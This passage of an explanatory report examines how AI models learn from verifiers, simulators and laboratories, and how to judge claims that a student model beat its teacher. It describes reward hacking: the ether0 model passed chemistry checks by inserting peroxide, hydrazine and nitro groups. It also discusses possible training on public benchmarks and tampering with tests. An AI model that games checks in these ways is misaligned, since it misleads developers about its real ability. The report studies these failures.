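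AlphaProof also attempted the 2024 IMO soon after the contest. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of the problems required an answer as well as a proof, so Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then solved three of the five problems, taking two to three days on each. One was the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

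### How faithful the translations are

Faithful translation matters little when a prover is practising, but it matters a great deal when a developer wants the answer to a particular question. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited 13 released versions of five widely used Lean benchmarks, about 10,300 problems in all. Their automatic checkers reported 4,833 findings. For 398 of these, the checkers also produced a certificate that a computer can confirm, such as a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions contradict each other.

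These figures are not an error rate, because the same problem may appear in several versions and many findings only point to a possible hazard. For example, Lean defines 2/0 as 0, so the checkers flag any division where they cannot show that the divisor is nonzero. Of the 398 proven cases, 208 come from one benchmark, ProverBench, in which the checkers found 199 added axioms.

FormalMath, the largest benchmark, had 141 proven cases of faulty statements among its 5,560 problems, which is at most 2.5%. The true share is probably higher, because these checkers cannot detect when a statement makes sense but means something different from the original.

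Faulty statements can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with proven faults and ran two small open provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were impossible to prove, but one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two. Other faults make problems too easy. A 1983 IMO problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, but some Lean versions keep only the inequality. When the researchers tested provers on a corrected version of ProofNet, a set of textbook exercises, pass rates fell.

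Researchers can look for unfaithful translations in several ways:

- *Compiling the statement.* This shows only that Lean can read it. Lean may even invent a definition for a misspelt variable, so the statement compiles with the wrong meaning.
- *Asking a model to compare it with the original.* On 92 problems chosen mostly because people had already reported faults, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its warnings were right. GPT-5.2 found 91%, with 24% of its warnings right. Both did poorly at spotting errors in how the Lean version expressed the logic of the problem. Newer models may do better.
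- *Trying to prove it.* A surprisingly easy proof of a hard problem is a warning sign. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved one of the open problems posed by Paul Erdős by exploiting a formulation weaker than the one he had intended. Nobody had noticed the fault until then.

Research mathematics is harder to translate because a theorem may depend on many specialised definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change the theorem's meaning. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers the main theorems of papers from a leading journal. The paper used an AI auditor to look for subtle errors in the theorems and the definitions behind them. It suggested that the auditor check definitions on special cases and try to prove or disprove special cases of the theorems. This combines the second and third methods above, so it can catch errors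 that are hard to see by reading alone.

### Using Lean to check a student's answers

Lean can also check answers to ordinary mathematics questions when the developer has no answer key. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) had a student attempt each question eight times and took its most common answer as the candidate. Their software translated the question and candidate into a Lean statement, which a prover then tried to prove. If it succeeded, the attempts that gave this answer earned a reward.

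Rewarding a student only for matching its most common answer works poorly because the student can become more confident in its own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that in one training run with majority voting, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

The table shows average scores on nine tests of mathematics, code and general ability. Chen and colleagues trained the students only on mathematics.

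| Student | Before training | Rewarded for the most common answer | Rewarded after a Lean check | Rewarded using true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.95 | 32.64 | 35.40 | 35.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.01 | 30.92 | 31.85 | 31.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.48 | 41.42 | 43.90 | 43.90 |

The Lean check closed nearly all of the gap between majority voting and true answers, so it was a good substitute for an answer key, at least for these students.

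A proof attempt could fail because the answer was wrong, the translation was bad or the prover wasn't good enough, and the choice of reward in these cases made a large difference. Rewarding the most common answer anyway lowered Qwen3-1.7B-Base to 28.26, worse than majority voting with no Lean check. Giving no reward led to 33.48. The version in the table instead favours the most common of the other answers. If four attempts give answer A, three give B and one gives C, and the proof of A fails, each attempt at B gets about +0.09, the attempt at C gets −0.25, and those at A get just under zero. Nothing shows that B is right, but the student still gets a training signal without being rewarded for an answer that failed the check.

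This check was far less strict than the Lean kernel. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right, and it accepted 88.0% of the right answers. Chen and colleagues attribute its errors to the stages before the prover, such as translation.

In the problem about two numbers that add up to 10, suppose a student says the largest possible product is 30. If the translation includes only the claim that the product never exceeds 30, it is true and easy to prove, so the wrong answer passes. A faithful translation must also include the claim that some pair of numbers has a product of 30, which is false.

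If half of the answers were right before the check, the figures imply a false acceptance rate of about 16%. That is closer to a grading model's rate than to the roughly 0.1% needed for hard problems. On a problem where 2% of attempts are right, only about 10% of the answers accepted by a checker with those error rates would be right. The training questions were easier than that, which may be why the students did so well. A student also gets no credit for a right answer that the prover cannot prove, so the prover's ability limits how much the student can learn from harder questions.

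### OpenAI's proofs of open problems

In February 2026, OpenAI published prose attempts at the First Proof problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness is hard to establish for such problems without expert review. In August, OpenAI released results with Lean proofs. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that each result solves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one.

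AlphaProof checks each step in Lean as it searches, but OpenAI's model Astra used Lean only at the end. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of Astra found the solutions, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and it then translated each argument into Lean.

Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscript runs to 249 pages and that the Lean files contain no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step. The absence of "sorry" is strong evidence that the proofs have no gaps, but it doesn't show that the formal statements match the open problems or that nobody added an axiom. Experts can check those two things without going through every step of all ten proofs.

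OpenAI put the cost of finding the solutions at about $2,000 in tokens. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) read this as the cost of each problem, but the wording thezvi quotes gives it as the total. Willison also points out that OpenAI did not say how many problems the model failed to solve. If the ten solutions and another 190 failures had each cost $200, the whole search would have cost $40,000.

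In October OpenAI released a much larger set of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), the company says the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Refereeing all 722 at the First Proof pace would take about 1,080 expert-days, or more than four working years. Until outside experts have read them, the manuscripts without Lean proofs are best treated as unchecked claims. For those with Lean proofs, the main question is whether the formal statements faithfully express the claimed results.

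### What still limits a student

A student that learns from Lean's proof checks isn't limited by a teacher's mistakes, but it can only work with mathematics that people or models have expressed in Lean. Hubert and colleagues left geometry out of their IMO tests because Mathlib did not support olympiad-style geometry well enough. They also had to add about 100 elementary theorems and some definitions for other subjects.

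AlphaProof's results varied widely between subjects. With the most compute, it solved 75.7% of the past IMO problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics. It also solved neither of the combinatorics problems at the 2024 IMO. The scores alone do not show whether the weak combinatorics results came from missing library material, poor translations or the problems themselves.

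The library also matters when a concept has more than one definition. The original ProofNet used its own definition of a "perfect set", a standard idea in analysis, because Mathlib had none at the time. Mathlib later added one. Mathematicians would use the two definitions interchangeably, but a Lean proof has to show that they are equivalent before it can apply theorems about one to the other. Research often needs new concepts, and Hubert and colleagues describe extending AlphaProof from solving problems to building theories as a considerable next step.

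Search also takes a lot of compute. AlphaProof's score on PutnamBench rose from 27.9% to 56.1% when its compute per problem increased 360,000-fold, from 2 TPU-minutes to 500 TPU-days. Checking a finished proof takes little compute, but finding one can take a great many attempts. Better training reduces that number, as it did for AlphaProof, so a student can surpass its teacher by proving new theorems or by finding the same proofs with less search.

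## Science that needs experiments

A computer can confirm a finished Lean proof with little compute, as often as a developer likes. In chemistry and materials science, someone has to make a substance and measure it to find out whether a prediction was right. That takes staff, equipment and time, and the same experiment can give different results on different days.

### What delay and cost do to training

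Suppose a training run needs a million checked attempts. If a computer can check each attempt in 30 seconds, 1,000 machines finish in about 8.3 hours. A laboratory that runs 1,000 experiments a day needs 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years. At ten cents per machine-hour, the computer checks cost about $830, while experiments at $10 each cost $10 million.

Slow experiments cause a separate problem, because reinforcement learning works in rounds. Suppose the million attempts form 1,000 rounds of 1,000 and each experiment takes a week. Even a laboratory with unlimited space would need 1,000 weeks, or 19 years, because each round has to wait for the results of the one before. Ten rounds of 100,000 would take ten weeks, but the student would have only ten chances to build on what it had learned. A single round of a million would take a week but would amount to filtering the attempts of an untrained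 student.

One way to reduce the number of experiments is to choose questions from which the student will learn more. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes how the research organisation FutureHouse used computer checks to train ether0, a 24B chemistry model. At times, up to 90% of the questions gave no training signal because every attempt earned the same reward. The team began returning to questions on which the student had recently had mixed results. In one comparison, this kept the share of useful questions above 40%, instead of letting it fall to nearly 20%. The same change in a laboratory could halve the number of experiments.

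Another way is to record more than pass or fail. A fair coin toss gives one bit of information. If an experiment succeeds 2% of the time, learning whether it succeeded gives only about 0.14 bits on average, because failure was nearly certain. A measurement that is equally likely to come out at any of 16 levels gives 4 bits, about 28 times as much. Four bits is an upper limit, and a student that receives one reward per answer uses much less.

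Noise increases the number of experiments needed. Suppose each experiment gives the wrong result 20% of the time, independently, on a problem where 2% of attempts are right. Of 1,000 attempts, 16 right ones and 196 wrong ones pass, so only 7.5% of the accepted attempts are right. Running every experiment three times and taking the majority result raises that to 15%. Retesting only the attempts that passed, and then retesting those that passed twice, takes 264 extra experiments instead of 2,000. This leaves about ten right attempts and eight wrong ones, so 57% are right, but it discards half of the right attempts.

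The table applies these changes to the run of a million attempts.

| Change | Experiments needed | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 2.7 years |
| Twice as many questions are useful | 500,000 | 1.4 years |
| Each experiment teaches as much as ten did | 100,000 | 100 days |
| Run every experiment three times | 3,000,000 | 8.2 years |
| Repeat only experiments that passed, up to twice | 1,264,000 | 3.5 years |

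Repeating experiments matters most for filtering and for claims of discovery. Reinforcement learning can work despite errors that change from one attempt to the next, so a developer using it may gain more from new attempts than from repeated ones. Repeating an experiment also does not correct for a badly calibrated instrument, which gives the same wrong reading every time.

### Machine-learning research

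Machine-learning experiments are among the fastest in any science because they run on computers, but they can still be slow compared with checking answers against a key. If testing an idea means training a small model for an hour on one processor, a million tests on 1,000 processors take about six weeks.

Developers already use AI agents for research of this kind when a program can score the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed measure, such as how efficiently a small language model trains. In one case, agents searched for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and reportedly did better than a limited human baseline.

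Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could also handle research without such a measure. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading conference, but had not made public. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

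The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both of their papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors', then dropped them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat on one question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, had much the same outcome.

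The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the human authors later identified, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So the agents failed despite having a usable checker, although a reviewer that rejects everything would also reject every bad paper. Reinforcement learning against such a reviewer would have little signal to learn from, because every attempt would fail.

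The evidence covers only two papers. The graders knew they were reading AI-written work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

Expert grading of this kind takes days per paper. The usual substitute, blind peer review, is noisy. In 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first one accepted. Together these figures imply that it would also have accepted about 17% of those the first one rejected. A student can therefore learn the engineering side of research from fast, exact scores, but it has to learn which questions are worth answering from much slower and less reliable judgments.

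### Predictive models in place of the laboratory

When an experiment is slow, a developer can check answers against a simulation or a model fitted to earlier experiments. ether0 combined such checks with answers from recorded experiments. Its training set had 640,730 questions whose answers are molecules or reactions.

| Task | Questions | How the checker decides |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the main product of a reaction | 61,205 | Compares the answer with the recorded product |
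| Change a molecule to make it more or less soluble | 115,977 | A predictive model estimates the new solubility |
| Propose a one-step route to a molecule | 67,252 | A catalogue confirms that the ingredients are for sale, and a model predicts what they would produce |
| Choose the molecule with a measured property, such as a scent | 15,849 | Compares the choice with the recorded measurement |

FutureHouse started with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. R1 got fewer than 1% of the questions right on many tasks, so FutureHouse kept its wrong answers too and used 14,021 examples mainly to teach the student how to reason about molecules. The team then trained seven specialists by reinforcement learning, each on one task or a group of related tasks. It collected 186,010 correct answers from the specialists, trained a single student on them and finished with reinforcement learning on all the tasks together.

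That last phase took four days and had 434 steps, each with four attempts at each of 768 questions, for a total of about 1.33 million checked attempts. A laboratory running 1,000 experiments a day would need 3.7 years to check that many, and another 27 years to check the specialists' roughly 10 million attempts.

On every task with open answers, ether0 scored higher than the general-purpose and chemistry models that Narayanan and colleagues compared it with. Its teacher, R1, had almost always failed, so ether0 had clearly learned to do things that R1 could not. The checks made this possible. In an early experiment, the same starting model learned to propose synthesis routes by reinforcement learning, without any examples from R1, even though it had no successes at first.

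How much the scores mean depends on the task. In reaction prediction, the student got 70% of new questions right, judged against what chemists had observed. For solubility and synthesis routes, the same predictive models supplied both the rewards and the scores, so a high score may partly reflect how well the student has learned to give answers those models rate highly. On multiple-choice questions about measured properties, where experiments supplied relatively few examples, ether0 scored 50.1%, slightly below the 52.2% of OpenAI's o1. It overtook the leading models on these questions only when each one came with a worked example.

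### How a simulator's errors become the student's

Some errors reach a student because training favours the answers with the highest scores. Suppose a simulator's errors are random from one molecule to the next, vary as much as the real differences between molecules, and, like those differences, follow a bell curve. On average, half of any predicted advantage is then error. A molecule predicted to be 3 units above the average is really about 1.5 units above it, and one predicted to be 4 units above is really about 2. The shortfall grows as the developer selects more strictly.

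Training makes matters worse when the student can learn what causes the error. A noisy experiment gives different errors on different days, but a simulator usually gives the same wrong result every time. If a simulator overestimates the solubility of every molecule that contains a certain chemical group by one unit, a student asked to raise solubility by one unit can exploit this error by adding the group to every molecule. All its answers will pass, even if none of the molecules dissolve any better in the laboratory.

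The ether0 team ran into the problem when it tried to reject implausible molecules using hand-written rules, machine-learned models and a standard score for how drug-like a molecule is. The student got past these checks by inserting oxygen-rich peroxide groups to use up the required number of oxygen atoms, or hydrazine groups to raise the predicted solubility. The team eventually accepted a molecule only if all its rings and small fragments had already appeared in molecules from its source data. The student then overused nitro groups, which are common enough to pass this test but which drug chemists prefer to avoid. The team removed answers with such groups from the distillation data and, for the last 50 training steps, added a bonus for avoiding them.

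The stricter test rejects any molecule with a ring that is missing from the records, even if a chemist could make it. This is a drawback for a student meant to go beyond what is known, but the team accepted it to stop the cheating.

Occasional real experiments could correct a simulator without replacing it. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic runs, when a perfect check was made every ten steps, the student's progress was delayed rather than stopped. For a run the size of ether0's final phase, checking that often would take about 130,000 experiments, or more than four months at 1,000 a day. Testing a random 1% of the attempts would take about two weeks at that rate. Moya and colleagues' results suggest that even a partial audit can help if the student has one dominant way of cheating.

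### Automated laboratories

Robots can run many small experiments side by side. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (June 2026) described a project with the company Molecule.one that used GPT-5.4, the company's chemistry agent Maria and an automated laboratory. The reaction was a form of Chan–Lam coupling, which chemists use to build drug-like molecules. It often has a poor yield, meaning that it produces only a small share of the possible product.

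According to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, GPT-5.4 chose the topic and suggested that a type of mild oxidant would help. People approved the experiments and made small corrections. Maria ran and analysed the first round, then GPT-5.4 studied the data and proposed a second. Over 10,080 reactions, the mean yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%.

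There were many reactions, but the model had only two rounds to learn from the results, and it seems to have done so by reading them, without retraining. A model can draw many conclusions from one round by reading a full table of yields, while reinforcement learning would reduce each reaction to a reward and need many rounds to learn from them. Reading the results is one way to get more from each experiment, but later projects lose what the model learned unless someone also trains on it. According to sjastrzebski's post from the Molecule.one side, *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, the whole project took three months from first idea to finished paper.

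Even a real experiment can be a proxy for another. The robots worked with tiny volumes, and Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, cautioned that measured yields tend to be lower at that scale than in larger reactions. Chemists therefore repeated 14 representative combinations by hand at normal scale. The additive raised the yield in 11 of them and more than doubled it in eight, so the small reactions were a good but imperfect guide.

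The dispute over A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for inorganic materials, shows how experimental checks can go wrong. Its targets came from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical method for calculating a crystal's energy. A compound is considered stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has lower energy. Robots tried to make the targets, and software identified the products from the patterns they produced when they scattered X-rays (X-ray diffraction). In 2023 the A-Lab team reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets.

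Leeman and colleagues re-examined the diffraction data and concluded that none of the compounds were new, a critique summarised in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026). A DFT calculation assumes that each element has its own place in the crystal, but in a real sample two elements may share a place at random. Leeman and colleagues thought that about two thirds of the reported compounds were more likely to be known materials with this kind of disorder, and that most of the rest were already in the literature. Powder diffraction can settle whether a compound is ordered or disordered only if someone fits both models to the data.

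The A-Lab team, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, responded in *Author Correction*. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, re-analysed the other 40 by hand, and confirmed 36. The diffraction data were inconclusive for the remaining four. The team also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the amended record as 36 compounds from 57 targets in 17 days.

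The A-Lab team counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes, and by that standard at most four of the 40 verdicts were wrong. All of the original 41 were wrong by Leeman and colleagues' standard for new materials. A student model rewarded by such a laboratory would learn either to make new materials or to remake known ones, depending on which standard the developer built into the reward.

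Even fast laboratories fall well short of the 1,000 experiments a day assumed earlier. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the company can make and measure more than 25 alloys a day. One of the largest projects by count, a biochemistry system from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, ran 36,000 experiments in six months, according to R&D World, or about 200 a day. OpenAI's announcement of the system, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), contrasted biology with mathematics and physics, where researchers can often evaluate ideas without physical experiments. The table shows how long a million checks would take at each pace.

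| Set-up | Recorded pace | Time for a million checks |
|---|---|---|
| Final phase of ether0, checked by computer | 1.33 million attempts in 4 days | 3 days |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks | 36,000 experiments in six months | 14 years |
| Radical AI | 25 alloys a day | 110 years |
| A-Lab | 57 targets in 17 days | 820 years |

The figures are rough, because these laboratories did different work and developers can build more. But a gap of a thousandfold or more is hard to close with equipment alone.

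### Slow studies

Some experiments take days or weeks no matter how many robots a laboratory has. Di Gianluca and colleagues tested how often compounds that DFT databases list as stable or nearly stable can be made. They tried to make 34 three-element compounds using a quick melting method. When the first measurement was promising, they could heat the sample for a week and measure it again.

| Outcome | Compounds |
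|---|---|
| The predicted structure formed | 6 |
| The right composition formed, with a different structure | 2 |
| Elements mixed at random where the prediction had them in order | 11 |
| The sample split into several materials | 11 |
| Something else formed that the researchers could not fully identify | 4 |

Only three of the six successes were clearly new compounds. Two were already in the literature, and the sixth was a close relative of a known material. The week of heating raised two of the new compounds to 91% and 97% of their samples, and the third reached 94%, but all three could already be identified straight after melting. A laboratory can therefore use the quick measurement to decide which samples to put through the slow one, as in the earlier example of repeating only the experiments that passed.

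Another method might still produce some of the compounds that the researchers failed to make. They also drew many of their targets from combinations of elements for which nobody had reported more than one compound. Predictions can be much better elsewhere. In one well-understood chemical family, Gautier and colleagues tried to make 16 compounds that they had predicted to be stable and made 15, each in the predicted structure. Narayan and colleagues took a similar approach to materials containing sulfur or selenium and made none of their 15 targets. A simulator may thus be most reliable where chemists already know a lot. If so, a student that moves away from known chemistry would earn more of its rewards from the simulator's errors.

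Some of these errors are predictable. The researchers also had a model that estimates how likely a compound's elements are to mix at random, using only its composition. It gave a probability of 20% or less to all six compounds that formed as predicted, and more than 50% to nine of the ten that turned out to be disordered versions of the prediction. Adding such a model to the reward would remove many false acceptances, but it would miss most of the samples that split into several materials, because they also had low scores.

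Delays can be far longer than a week. A laboratory developing an alloy to last ten years can test thousands of samples at once, but it gets only one round of true results per decade. Accelerated ageing tests are faster, but they are also stand-ins, and a student model could learn to exploit their errors.

### Does private experimental data decide who leads?

Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT and co-founded the materials company Periodic Labs, argues that an AI scientist has to run its own experiments. In a podcast interview reported in 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026, in Chinese), he says that published results in materials science are noisy and that two groups running the same experiment may reach different conclusions. Papers leave out important details and almost never report failures, so a model trained on them learns from a very biased sample. Even a system that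 had absorbed all published knowledge and run every simulation would still have several possible accounts of the world, and would need experiments to find out which was true.

If he is right, the developers with the best laboratories will pull ahead, and a student trained only on a teacher's outputs will inherit the gaps in the teacher's training data. In September 2026 Periodic released Periodic Neon, a model it had trained further on its own laboratory data to interpret X-ray diffraction patterns. Periodic claims that the model beats GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark the company built. An independent test would make the claim more convincing, but the task is well chosen, since misread diffraction patterns were central to the A-Lab dispute.

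The opposing view is that reasoning learned from a teacher, together with simulation and public data, can give a student most of what it needs, and that a few experiments can supply the rest. ether0 is good evidence for this. It reached 70% on reaction prediction after seeing 46,000 reactions, while a specialised model trained on nearly 480,000 reactions, mostly from patents, scored 64.1% on the same test. When retrained on ether0's smaller dataset, the specialised model never got past 30%. The student's general knowledge had made each recorded experiment much more useful. The Chan–Lam project also supports this view, because a general-purpose model suggested the additive before the laboratory had run any experiments.

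Fedus's own account gives this view some support. Once Periodic had set up even a small laboratory, its scientists had more data than they could understand and asked for help. He also chose materials partly because good simulators already exist for many of them.

The disagreement depends largely on how good the public data and simulators are in a given field. ether0 could rely on decades of recorded reactions and a large catalogue of known molecules, and Fedus complains that materials science has no equivalent. In that field, better reasoning may mainly produce candidates that pass the simulation. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tested seven leading models on finding heat-conducting insulators for computer chips. The models averaged 1.3 to 4.0 candidates per run that passed the simulated tests, but only GPT-5.6 Sol found one with a plausible way to make it. The benchmark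 is small, and the company has its own interest in new materials and was still trying to make the candidates in its laboratory. Still, a student could rise far up the simulated ranking without finding anything that a factory could use.

Private data is therefore likely to matter most where simulators fail systematically and published papers leave out the failures. A stronger test would take two students with the same teacher and simulators, train only one on private laboratory results, and have an outside laboratory try to make what each proposes.

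## Judging a claim that a student has overtaken its teacher

Training two students from the same teacher requires a laboratory's cooperation. An outsider usually has much less information, often only a score published by the student's developer, but can still test the claim by asking a few questions. Who was the teacher? Which checker produced the score, and could the student have trained on that checker? How do the two models compare on private tests, with the same tools and computing power? Do people accept the student's work, and does the result still hold some months later?

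Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 as a further-trained version of its July model, Kimi K3. The news site The Information reported that Moonshot had trained K3.1 Pro on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro beat Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. If both reports are right, the student overtook its teacher on at least that test.

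### Who the teacher was

The best evidence is the developer's own account of the training. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents for a report that The Straits Times carried as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The teacher is named in some of these documents. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. When the teacher is named, anyone can compare the two models. But the documents mostly describe students much smaller than K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

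The teacher's developer can also see who is querying its model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). An Economist article carried by Hindustan Times cites a September report by Anthropic that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, an average of more than 36 million per firm. For comparison, DeepSeek trained its R1 students on about 800,000 samples.

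The count comes from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders cannot inspect. It shows only that firms collected messages, and some firms may have been testing a rival's product or using it to write code. Anthropic competes with these firms and argues that their models are a security risk, so it has an interest in making the accusation. But it expects its countermeasures to cost about 5–7% of its revenue, which suggests that it believes its figures. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to build competing models. Both companies have moved to close an exploit, found in August, that let Chinese firms read the reasoning that the two companies' models produce while solving problems.

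The Economist also reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes call themselves Claude or ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence, because a student could pick up the names from the text by those models that is all over the internet.

Only one press report supports the claim that Astra was K3.1 Pro's teacher. If Anthropic's accusation is also right, K3.1 Pro may have learned from Claude too. If it learned terminal work from Claude, beating Astra would not mean it had overtaken its teacher, because Moonshot's own figures for Terminal-Bench 4.0 put Claude Opus 5.5 slightly ahead of K3.1 Pro.

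How much the teacher contributed is a separate dispute. According to Reuters, a US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have closed much of the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property.

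There is evidence that Moonshot did original work on Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes a new attention design, in which most layers keep a fixed-size memory instead of comparing each new token with every earlier one. Moonshot claims that this and other changes made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for its previous model. Anastasios Angelopoulos, chief executive of the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information in July that K3 challenged the view that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. But Moonshot could have trained K3 efficiently and still used another model as a teacher, because a better architecture learns more from any data, including another model's answers.

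### The checker behind the score

News.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot's figures for Terminal-Bench 4.0 were 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 58.2% for Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, and that nobody had independently checked them. The benchmark grades each task with a partial set of tests.

The benchmark has only 66 tasks, so the lead over Astra is about five tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of terminal work, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 8 points, which is more than the lead. Another 66 tasks of the same kind might well put Astra in front.

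Moonshot's other results were mixed. kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Astra scored 95.9% on computer-aided design with tools, against 92.7% for K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's own stress test for made-up answers, K3.1 Pro made up answers 8.3% of the time and Astra 5.5%. "Beats Astra" was therefore a claim about one benchmark from a longer list, and a developer that reports many benchmarks will often find one on which its model leads.

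Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of language models, later ran Terminal-Bench 4.0 itself. K3.1 Pro came first with 67%, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report on a Chinese technology news site. Artificial Analysis runs every model through the same software and grades the work in a separate container that the model cannot reach, so the model is unlikely to have earned its score by tampering with the tests. Moonshot's figure for its own model was sound, but the independent run doesn't show whether the model had seen the tasks before.

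### Could the student have trained on the test?

Anyone can download the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0. K3 scored 13% on it in Moonshot's figures, and about three months later K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%. Moonshot used substantially more computing for the further training, and its reinforcement learning included tasks in at least one related area, cybersecurity, so a large gain from practice on similar tasks is plausible. The gain could also plausibly have come from practice on the benchmark's own tasks, or from training on a teacher's solutions to them, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone.

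A private coding test gives some indication of whether K3.1 Pro trained on Terminal-Bench, which is public. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks in real open-source projects, which its maker, Cognition, keeps private. K3.1 Pro scored 25.5%, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon (25.7%) and behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (28%), which it beats by 14 points on Artificial Analysis's overall index. A model that had trained on Terminal-Bench would likewise come first there and get an ordinary result on FrontierCode. But FrontierCode also grades whether a change is fit to merge, so a student that had only learned to pass tests would do worse on it too, even if it had never seen Terminal-Bench.

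A cleaner method is to compare how much each model's score drops between two sets of tasks of the same kind, one public and one private. Suppose the student scores 66% on the public tasks and 50% on the private ones, while the teacher scores 58% and 50%. The private tasks are evidently harder, since the teacher's score drops 8 points. The student's drops 16, and the most obvious explanation for the extra 8 or so is that it was trained on the public tasks.

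Private tests can also leak when a tester runs them through the developer's own service, because the questions pass through the developer's computers. Open weights avoid this, because testers can run the model on their own machines. Artificial Analysis now lists K3.1 Pro among the models whose weights anyone can download (Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*). However, Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training of the open version, which scored 81.0% on an internal hacking test where the original scored 90.5%, so results for one version may not hold for the other.

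### Why the index score fell from 55 to 46

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. On version 4.3, K3.1 Pro scored 55, fourth among all models, and Astra scored 53. On version 5, released in late October, K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Astra 57. About 60% of the weight in version 5 goes to tests with private questions or hidden answers. IT之家 concluded that the new version had removed gains that came from optimising for public tests.

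The drop fits that explanation but does not prove it, because the contents of the index also changed. Scores on this index can change a lot while a model stays the same. K3 scored 57 in July, when Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third, but 44 on the version in use by the autumn (Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Kimi K3*). In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores had risen slightly after an update that included new grading models.

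The extra weight on private tests is too small to explain the fall by itself. That weight was already above 40% in version 4.3, according to a post by Artificial Analysis, so it rose by less than 20 percentage points. If nothing else had changed, and the weights within each group had stayed in proportion, then

change in lead = change in private weight × (lead on private tests − lead on public tests).

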